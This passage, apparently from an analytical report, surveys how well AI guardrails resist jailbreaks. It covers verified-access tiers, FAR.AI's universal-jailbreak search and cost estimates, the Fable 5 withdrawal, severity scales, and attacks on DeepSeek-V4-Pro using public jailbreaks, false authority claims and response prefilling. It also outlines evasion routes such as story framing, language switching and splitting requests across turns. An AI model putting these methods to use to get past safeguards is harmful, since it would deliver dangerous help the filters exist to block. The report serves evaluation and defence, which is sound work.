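| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | High-risk testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

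Individuals must provide government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Even for the lowest tier, an organisation must confirm that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys at that tier. These requirements make sense because an account with fewer safeguards is more valuable to a thief.

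Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. A testing firm can prove its standing with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest tier.

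These conditions favour established companies. An independent researcher, however skilled or honest, can get Defense Access but not permission for the offensive work in the higher tiers. A new testing firm may have to wait until it is a year old. Anthropic lets applicants reapply after seven days, and someone who qualifies only for a lower tier can use it in the meantime.

By default, approval covers only work on the member's own systems and independent bug hunting. A firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs separate approval for each service. Members must let Anthropic retain their data unless their organisation has an exemption. Ransom demands, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage remain forbidden at every tier. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block some permitted work.

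Biologists need a separate programme, because approval for security work doesn't relax the biology filters. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic planned to admit a small number of researchers to one. It has since introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. It considers their biosafety and security controls and what they intend to do. Its models can then answer their dual-use questions in more detail.

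## How well guardrails hold against deliberate attack

A filter that catches 95% of the harmful exchanges in ordinary traffic may catch far fewer from someone who is trying to get past it. The 95% is an average over ordinary requests, and an attacker can choose requests that the filter misses. Suppose a filter recognises a dangerous question in 999 phrasings out of 1,000. An attacker who finds the remaining phrasing can get past the filter every time by using it.

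An attacker can also keep trying, and one success may be enough. Gray Swan ran a public contest from 16 to 27 November 2026 in which people tried to break 24 models. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4% against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. Even at 0.3%, a thousand attempts would produce about three successes on average.

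These rates depend heavily on the attacker's skill. Gray Swan lists 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people for the contest. Only 1,179 of them succeeded at all, and they averaged about 133 successful attacks each. A good attacker can therefore do better than the average over all attempts suggests, while most people would do worse.

### What the attacker learns from a failure

The easiest way to test a guardrail is to run a fixed set of attacks against it. MLCommons does this in its Jailbreak Benchmark, which applies known attack techniques and grades the responses by the same rules as its ordinary safety test. The difference between a model's scores on the two tests is its "resilience gap". Fixed tests are good for comparing models because every model faces the same attacks. But the attacks don't change when a model blocks them, and developers can train against any that become public.

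Human red-teamers adjust their approach after each response, as participants did in the contests to bypass Anthropic's classifiers. The results depend on who takes part, how long they spend and what they are paid.

In an adaptive attack, software automates this process by sending a prompt, examining the response, altering the prompt and trying again, often many times. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count an attack as adaptive (or "dynamic", in their terms) only if it uses the target's responses, so a program that rewrites a prompt once without seeing how the target reacts still produces a fixed attack. They note that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, but that each search is expensive.

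### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

Timm and colleagues work with FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards. In July 2026 they published a comparison of four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

They started with 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests that would be dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and the other half openly stated a harmful purpose. Two outside experts reviewed each technical request. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous requests overlap more with legitimate work.

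The team then collected 67 attack techniques, most adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Each attack combined a main technique with optional additions, allowing more than 100 million combinations. A program chose 1,000 at random, spread evenly across the main techniques, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

Running all 1,500 combinations on every goal against four models would have taken more than two million conversations, so the researchers used three stages and judged each combination separately for each model and domain.

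1. They tried every combination on eight goals per domain, and kept those that succeeded on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new goals per domain, and kept those that succeeded on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 goals in the domain. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75%, or 54 goals.

A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the responses. A response counted as a success only if it gave usable help, addressed the attacker's goal, and contained at least half of the harmful information on a checklist for that goal.

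| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,000 (estimate) | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,000 (estimate) | 0 |

About 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini, the rates were 46% and 2%. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to any particular model, so someone who focused on Grok or Gemini could probably succeed more often.

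Older models from the same companies gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either. The ten biological jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains.

FAR.AI also published a "Minimal Standard", under which a model should resist the techniques in this test, alone and in combination. Timm and colleagues argue that any developer could meet it with publicly described defences that competitors already use. They recommend checks on inputs, outputs, the model's reasoning and its internal activations, along with training that stops users from overriding a developer's instructions. Failing the standard is strong evidence of weak safeguards, but a model can pass it and still be easy to break in some other way.

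### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 for Grok is simply what the team spent on random search divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak faces a different cost, which Timm and colleagues estimate roughly as

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works

They assume that the attacker tries each combination on eight goals and fully tests only those that look promising. A full test takes 103 attempts, so if a share s of combinations passes the first screen, the average number of attempts per combination is

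8 + s × (103 − 8)

If one combination in ten passes, this comes to 17.5 attempts instead of 103. The attacker saves money the same way a defender does by running a cascade. The estimate also allows for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one jailbreak are harder to come across than ten unrelated ones.

By this measure, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the results when it describes a $58 attack on Grok that worked in every domain. The post also puts the price of breaking Grok for cyberattacks at $24, but the technical report's estimate for a single jailbreak in that domain is $206.

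According to the launch post, the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold. The technical report estimates a cost of at least $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about 70 to 140 times the cost for Grok and 24 to 46 times the cost for Gemini. The true gap could be larger because $14,200 is only a lower limit. These figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

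### What "none" means

Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations doesn't show that none exist. If a share p of all combinations works, the chance of missing every one of them in 1,000 independent trials is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the true rate for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could be as high as 0.3% without making the result surprising. In a space of 100 million combinations, that would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The real number may well be zero, and the expert's 500 failures are some evidence that it is low, but the test can't distinguish a model with none from one with many thousands.

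The grader also missed real jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 responses and found that the grader had overlooked 58 of 246 successful ones, or 23.6%. It wrongly counted a failed attack as a success only 2.3% of the time. If its misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of goals to score 75%:

0.75 / (1 − 0.236) ≈ 0.98

In biology, the grader missed a third of successful responses, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67% on average and fail to qualify as universal. The misses can't be evenly spread, because ten biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 did qualify, but they may partly explain the lack of universal jailbreaks in biology.

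All 246 of those successful responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. People also checked 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreaks, so the grader's miss rate on those two models is unknown. Grading errors are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 385 to zero, but they could hide a few jailbreaks.

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them for so many combinations and goals would have cost too much. This makes the test least informative about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the models for which adaptive attacks matter most. The team also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the results could exaggerate the danger from Grok and Gemini. However, the report cites research suggesting that jailbreaks now reduce the strongest models' abilities only slightly.

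The study doesn't report how many harmless requests each model refused, and a model that refused everything would have got a perfect result. This matters for Fable 5, which FAR.AI tested in the week of 13 July, before Anthropic relaxed the broad biology filter. Fable 5's result doesn't show how well the current filter holds.

### Newer results

Gray Swan's misuse tests cover some of the newer models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released since July. The tests measure the chance that a single jailbreak attempt, of one or more messages, gets help with chemical or biological weapons.

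| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 13% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, and a 44% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. The actual chances are probably lower, as they are with repeated injection attempts. A single success also falls far short of a universal jailbreak, and these rates can't show whether Google has closed the gap that FAR.AI found.

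On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that counts both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. Counting answers to harmless requests corrects the main omission in FAR.AI's study, because a model can't get a top score by refusing everything. The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common attack techniques. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, so any guardrails there affect the score.

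However, the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so it doesn't test the hardest decisions, such as whether to help a virologist or a penetration tester. Artificial Analysis plans to add more nuanced harms and more sophisticated attacks in later versions.

### Where guardrails keep failing

Random search and the expert in FAR.AI's study mostly found the same weaknesses. Their success rates across the two vulnerable models and five domains had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings. A developer can therefore learn a lot about where a model is weak from cheap automated tests, though an expert will exploit those weaknesses more often.

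Many failures happen when an attacker disguises what a request is about, for instance with a story, a code word or a half-finished document, but the model still understands it. Google's probe for Gemini often missed attacks rewritten as stories. Exchange classifiers reduce this problem but don't remove it.

A guardrail can also misjudge a request because it lacks context, even when it interprets the text correctly. A user may spread a harmful request over several messages or accounts, or claim an authority that the guardrail can't check. Timm and colleagues advise developers to give filters the conversation history. This would help with a request spread over several turns, but not with a false claim to be a licensed penetration tester.

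Attackers can use unfamiliar formats and languages to get past guardrails. A large model may be able to process encoded text, words in a picture or a language with little training data, while a small guard model trained mostly on ordinary English cannot. Guard models' weak results in African languages suggest that switching languages may be enough, without a clever disguise.

An attack can exploit several of these weaknesses at once, and a guardrail that handles each one alone may then fail. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test combinations of techniques as well as individual jailbreaks.

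### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, a single reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 three days after its release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told government officials that its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

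On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat in detail. At about 5.30 p.m., the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended everyone's access, and by about 10 p.m. Fable 5 was offline.

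Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had given access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers blocked as part of their safety margin.

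Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the ban by fixing the problem or pausing access.

Anthropic has the better argument about the danger, since attackers gain little from a demonstration if a small, older model can write it too. But Anthropic's tests don't excuse the classifier's failure, because the safeguards were supposed to block this kind of use, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* points out. Officials also had only hours to decide, and they couldn't be sure that a technique that exposed routine abilities wouldn't expose more dangerous ones.

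Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure covers only that technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks new ones. Anthropic also reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a limited group, which Fortune (2026) puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In late June, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, reportedly because of similar cybersecurity concerns.

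### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate the severity of the Amazon jailbreak. Anthropic now describes three broad levels of severity. A minor jailbreak gets through the safety margin but unlocks only behaviour that is probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June to be minor.

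It also published a draft cybersecurity scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which Anthropic developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It adds up scores on four measures.

| Measure | What it asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
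| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | It works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI does it take to turn it into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

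If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer couldn't quickly fix the weakness.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

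By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak provided no capability gain, so the finding that took Fable 5 offline would rate as only informational. That may be correct, but a company that scores jailbreaks of its own products has an incentive to conclude that other tools can do the same. The scale also gives a jailbreak of Fable 5 a low score when competitors' safeguards are so weak that an attacker can easily get the same help from their models. Each developer could then treat its own failures as minor because the others are failing too.

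In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that it grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble the first three measures in Anthropic's draft. Ferreira compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* makes the same comparison for Anthropic's scale, and argues that AI companies have come to a conclusion that software security specialists reached years ago.

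The severity of a jailbreak is harder to score than that of most software flaws, because a jailbreak may work on only some attempts and a repair may stop only one version of it. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and has reported jailbreaks to many developers, describes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* developers who listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared scale would give both sides the same terms, but it wouldn't settle disputes over severity if the developer always had the final say on the score.

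### Do layered defences raise the cost enough?

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that guardrails can be broken. Anthropic itself says it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. People disagree about whether several imperfect layers can make an attack so slow, expensive and easy to notice that most attackers fail.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, but it also found vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who works at the institute, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. A universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, while one for other harmful content took ten minutes.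 Davies attributes the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards, since a model's general ability was only weakly related to how well it resisted jailbreaks.

Supporters of layered defence argue that the layers don't have to stop every attack, because someone who has to spend hours probing a model is more likely to be detected and banned. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave worked on such attacks for a decade and was until recently pessimistic about defending against them, but has moved closer to this view, partly because models can now reason.

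Sceptics reply that a determined attacker can spend seven hours. The $14,200 lower limit for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is less than half the $35,000 that Anthropic has offered in its bounty programme, and a small expense for a government or a successful extortion gang. The cost of discovery also doesn't protect against people who get a finished jailbreak from someone else. An attack that beats one layer may also beat the others.

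How well guardrails hold depends heavily on how long the attacker needs help. If a project takes 60 days and the developer blocks each jailbreak after five days, the attacker needs 12 jailbreaks. Finding them takes two hours at ten minutes each, but at seven hours each it takes 84 hours of expert work, with a new chance of detection every time. That could be a serious obstacle for an amateur trying to make a biological weapon. But an attacker who saves up questions to ask all at once, or a thief who wants a single piece of working attack code, needs only one jailbreak.

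Layered guardrails have made the best-protected models much harder to break, and this probably stops many people with little skill or patience. No test has shown that they stop a well-funded team using adaptive attacks. They also protect only the model they surround, so in July an attacker who failed to jailbreak Fable 5 could have spent at most a few hundred dollars to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

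## Why some models lack the guardrails that others have

Grok 4.5 did badly in FAR.AI's tests despite having the highest capability score of any Grok model in F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026). People who say that "mid-tier" models lack good guardrails can mean quite different models, which lack them for different reasons.

People who say a model lacks guardrails may mean a developer's smaller or cheaper model, such as Claude Haiku or Sonnet as opposed to Opus or Fable. That developer knows how to build strong guardrails and has to decide whether the cheaper model needs them. They may mean a model of any size from a developer that has invested less in safeguards, such as Grok 4.5. Or they may mean an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Its developer may filter requests on its own service, but the download doesn't include those filters.

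One model can fit several of these descriptions. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is cheap and open-weight, and FAR.AI found it easy to jailbreak even on DeepSeek's own service.

### How developers decide which models to protect

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as the company explained it in May 2025, a model needs stronger safeguards if it reaches a capability threshold or if the company can't yet show that it is far enough below one. Until that month, every Claude model ran under a baseline standard called ASL-2, which relied on training the model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. Claude Opus 4 was the first to run under ASL-3, which added real-time classifiers.

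Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standard to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it. It did so partly to practise using the new protections before they became necessary, and left open the possibility of removing them later. It had already decided that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them.

Other companies made similar distinctions between models that summer. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) lists the models that their developers thought might have dangerous biological abilities: Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and Grok 4. The same companies had claimed that Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-pro lacked such abilities, so those models didn't need robust safeguards.

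Stein-Perlman objects that the companies never showed that their models were below the threshold. Leading models were already outscoring almost all expert virologists on questions from the experts' own specialties. A good exam score doesn't prove that a model could guide a novice through laboratory work, so the companies may have been right. But a developer avoids the cost of safeguards by judging its own model to be below the threshold, which is a reason to want better evidence.

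Anthropic's cheaper models have since crossed the threshold. In its October 2026 model reports, Anthropic (2026) treats all its newest models as having reached "CB-1", meaning that they could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. All of them therefore have classifiers to block such help. Some also have a broader filter on biology research that could be used for good or harm.

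| Model | Release | Filter on help with known weapons | Broader filter on dual-use biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Yes | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Yes | More permissive, for vetted users |

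Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, so the difference between them depends entirely on who is using it.

Anthropic put the broader filter on Opus 5.5 but not on Sonnet 5.5, on the grounds that Sonnet 5.5 struggles with the long, open-ended research that a new weapon would require. A threshold doesn't explain this difference either, because Anthropic judged that none of these models had reached CB-2, its next threshold, which concerns help with new kinds of weapons. The two models are also close on Anthropic's general capability index, with Opus 5.5 at 169.12 and Sonnet 5.5 at 167.93.

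This is a close judgment. The report on Sonnet 5.5 rates its abilities in this area at or below those of Opus 5, while the report on Haiku 5.5 seems to place Sonnet 5.5 above Opus 5. Anthropic also does less testing on its smallest model, Haiku 5.5. It checked that model's weapons-related abilities only with automated tests, without the human experts and participants it uses for frontier models.

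OpenAI also has thresholds, called "High" and "Critical". The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses OpenAI's flagship, Astra, together with a second model, Sol, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. But models assessed together don't necessarily run exactly the same classifiers.

### Why a guardrail costs relatively more on a small model

A developer has to run the guardrail as well as the model, and the same guardrail takes up a larger share of a cheap model's budget:

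extra cost = cost of the guardrail / cost of the model

If a guard model uses one unit of compute per exchange, it adds 5% to the compute needed to run a large model that uses 20 units, and 100% for a model of its own size.

A cheap model's price leaves little room for the cost of guardrails. According to F5 Labs, a million output tokens cost $25 from Claude Opus 4.8 and $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A guardrail that cost 50 cents per million tokens would equal 2% of Claude's price but 57% of DeepSeek's.

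A cascade removes most of this difficulty. If a probe that uses almost no compute screens all traffic and sends 5.5% of it to the guard model, as in Anthropic's production system, the extra compute falls to about 5.5% for the small model and 0.3% for the large one.

The probe brings a different expense, because the developer has to retrain it, retest it and reset its thresholds for every model. If this work costs $200,000, it adds 0.02 cents to each exchange when spread over a billion exchanges, but two cents when spread over ten million. Two cents is more than 20 times the price of a 1,000-token answer from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A developer can easily afford a probe for a popular small model, but may not be able to for a specialised one with few users.

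Classifiers that read text are easier to reuse across models. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 the same automated filters it had used for Opus 5. So cost is a good reason for a developer to spend less on guardrails for a small model, but not for a large company to leave them out.

Guardrails also frustrate customers by sometimes blocking harmless content, which customers notice sooner than an attack that failed. Kaj Sotala, commenting on Stein-Perlman's post, said that Claude Opus had stopped in the middle of a sentence about a fictional galactic empire. He suspected that some genetically engineered characters in the story had set off the biology filter. A developer that believes its model can't help much with weapons has little reason to interrupt its users this way.

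Some sellers go further and advertise that their models don't refuse requests. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* promotes a version of the model, labelled 0813, that didn't refuse any of the 840 security tasks in the company's test. Each success also cost half as much as it did with the top-scoring model. Such marketing shows that developers can lose business if their guardrails are strict. The lack of refusals doesn't prove that the model's safeguards are broken, because the tasks involved real vulnerabilities in real software, which defenders need to study.

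### Whether cheaper models are easier to attack

Haiku is cheaper than Opus, so comparing them tests whether cheaper models are always less protected. Anthropic's October reports include tests of how often each model refuses harmful work and how often it follows planted instructions. The tests mostly measure the models alone, without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. A dash in the table means the reports give no figure.

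| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused | Injection succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% | 83.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% | – |

Haiku 5.5 refused slightly more harmful requests than Opus 5.5, a much larger model. The coding test had only 61 harmful requests, each repeated ten times, so the gap amounts to about two requests and may be due to chance. The difference between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5 is far too large to dismiss as chance. Haiku 5.5 also helped with 98.9% of permitted security requests, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5, so its improvement didn't come from refusing requests indiscriminately.

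A model's age therefore seems to matter more than its size, at least within this family. An earlier comparison of attacks on models operating a computer is consistent with this. Attacks succeeded 2.25% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 2.50% against Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model of the same period, but only 0.07% against the newer Fable 5.1.

Size still affected how often injections succeeded. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded seven times as often against Haiku 5.5 as against Opus 5.5. Success rates also varied with the type of work, from 0.2% in coding and 4.0% in tool use to 24.4% when Haiku operated a computer through its screen. The last figure is a concern because Anthropic recommends Haiku for browser use.

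Haiku 5.5 did better against an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts in each of 54 coding and computer scenarios. Fewer than one in a thousand attempts succeeded. But the attacker had trained on older Claude models, so it may not have learned how to attack a newer one. For a company that uses Haiku 5.5 to operate a computer, 24.4% is the safer figure to plan around.

Gray Swan's own misuse tests suggest that a model's resistance to misuse depends more on who developed it than on its place in the developer's product range. GPT-6.2 Sol resisted requests for help with chemical and biological weapons nearly as well as OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, and both did clearly better than Google's Gemini 4 Neon. GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break in the November contest, isn't part of the flagship Astra line either.

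F5 Labs publishes the most favourable figures for small models. Its security index, CASI, measures resistance to common injections and jailbreaks. The August scores were 98.01 for Fable 5, 97.62 for Sonnet 5 and 97.40 for Haiku 4.5. By November, according to F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5 ranked above both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

F5 sells AI security products, so its scores also serve as marketing. It rated Haiku 4.5 almost as secure as Fable 5, which is hard to reconcile with the Gray Swan benchmark, where attackers could hijack Haiku 4.5 within 15 attempts 83% of the time. A model can do very well against common attacks and still be easy to hijack with new ones.

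Small models do less well in results from across the whole market. The *genai safety benchmark 2026* (2026) from TELUS Digital, which sells AI services to businesses, found much higher attack success rates for small open-source models than for large flagships, with the widest gap at the smallest sizes. Attacks also succeeded 19.9% of the time against models that reason before answering and 55.1% against those that don't, though reasoning models tend to be newer and larger, so the reasoning itself may account for only part of that difference. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's, because a small model from a company with strong safeguards can be well protected even if the average small model isn't.

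### Whether the model or the service refused

A safety score can reflect the model's training, the filters around it, or both, so a comparison between a commercial model and an open-weight one is easy to misread.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index counts the filters on commercial developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. An attacker would face the same conditions, so the comparison is a fair measure of who can get harmful help, but a less fair measure of how well each developer trained its model. Artificial Analysis usefully separates blocks by the API from refusals by the model, since only the refusals carry over when the model runs outside the developer's service.

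A model may refuse harmful requests much less reliably on its own than with outside safeguards. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, examined several versions of OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version with its outside biological classifiers turned off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, while versions with the full production safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

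A test of the finished product would have missed this weakness because the classifiers hid it. If OpenAI had published the early version's weights, users would have got a model that rarely refused these requests. The weakness was in a flagship model, which also undermines any simple ranking by tier.

### Developers that do less

When Stein-Perlman compared company safeguards in August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had published reasonable plans for their classifiers and decent evidence that they worked. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its own. xAI said it had deployed filters for biological and chemical weapons but didn't explain what they were or how well they worked, and its model Grok answered direct questions about making a nerve agent. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that xAI's filters might be deliberately narrow and effective within that scope.

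A developer's ranking can change quickly. In F5's tests, the security score fell from 70.28 for Grok 4.3 to 45.20 for Grok 4.5, the lowest on its leaderboard. Grok 4.7 then scored 93.31 in November, just above Claude Opus 5. FAR.AI didn't find the same drop between the first two versions, so the exact scores are not very reliable. But if even part of the later improvement is real, Grok's earlier weakness came from its developer's choices rather than from any difficulty in protecting a model of that size.

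Company policies can also let developers weaken their safeguards in response to a competitor's weak ones. Stein-Perlman quotes clauses from 2025 that let Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reduce their safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI's clause was the most restrictive, requiring the company to confirm the competitor's release, announce the change, judge that the overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the competitor.

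These clauses have some logic, because a strong filter on one model prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But a company under pressure to cut refusals could also use them as an excuse, arguing that its own filters no longer matter because one rival is careless.

### What happened to DeepSeek-V4-Pro

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's attack in May on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. The test covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request for harmful help. The researchers then tried three kinds of attack, none of which required machine learning expertise.

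| Kind of attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker had to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak written for an older DeepSeek model | 100% | 15 minutes | The user's prompt |
| False claim of authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes | The prompt and the developer's instructions |
| Text inserted at the start of the model's response | 99.6% | 150 minutes | The prompt, the instructions and the start of the response |

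The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so an attacker would lose little by breaking the safeguards.

The public jailbreak had circulated on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model. Struppek and colleagues infer that any updates to the safeguards had failed to fix a publicly known weakness. They ran all their attacks through DeepSeek's official service, so the missing protection can't be explained by someone downloading the model and running it without the filters. Either the official service had no filter for these requests or its filter didn't work.

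Standard tests gave little warning of this. Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared open models with Claude Opus 4.8 and gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 93.5 out of 100 for resisting two well-known automated jailbreak methods. A buyer who saw only that score, or who tried a few direct requests, would have thought the model reasonably safe. Its prompt injection score of 59.02 was a clearer warning, since the other three models each scored above 99.

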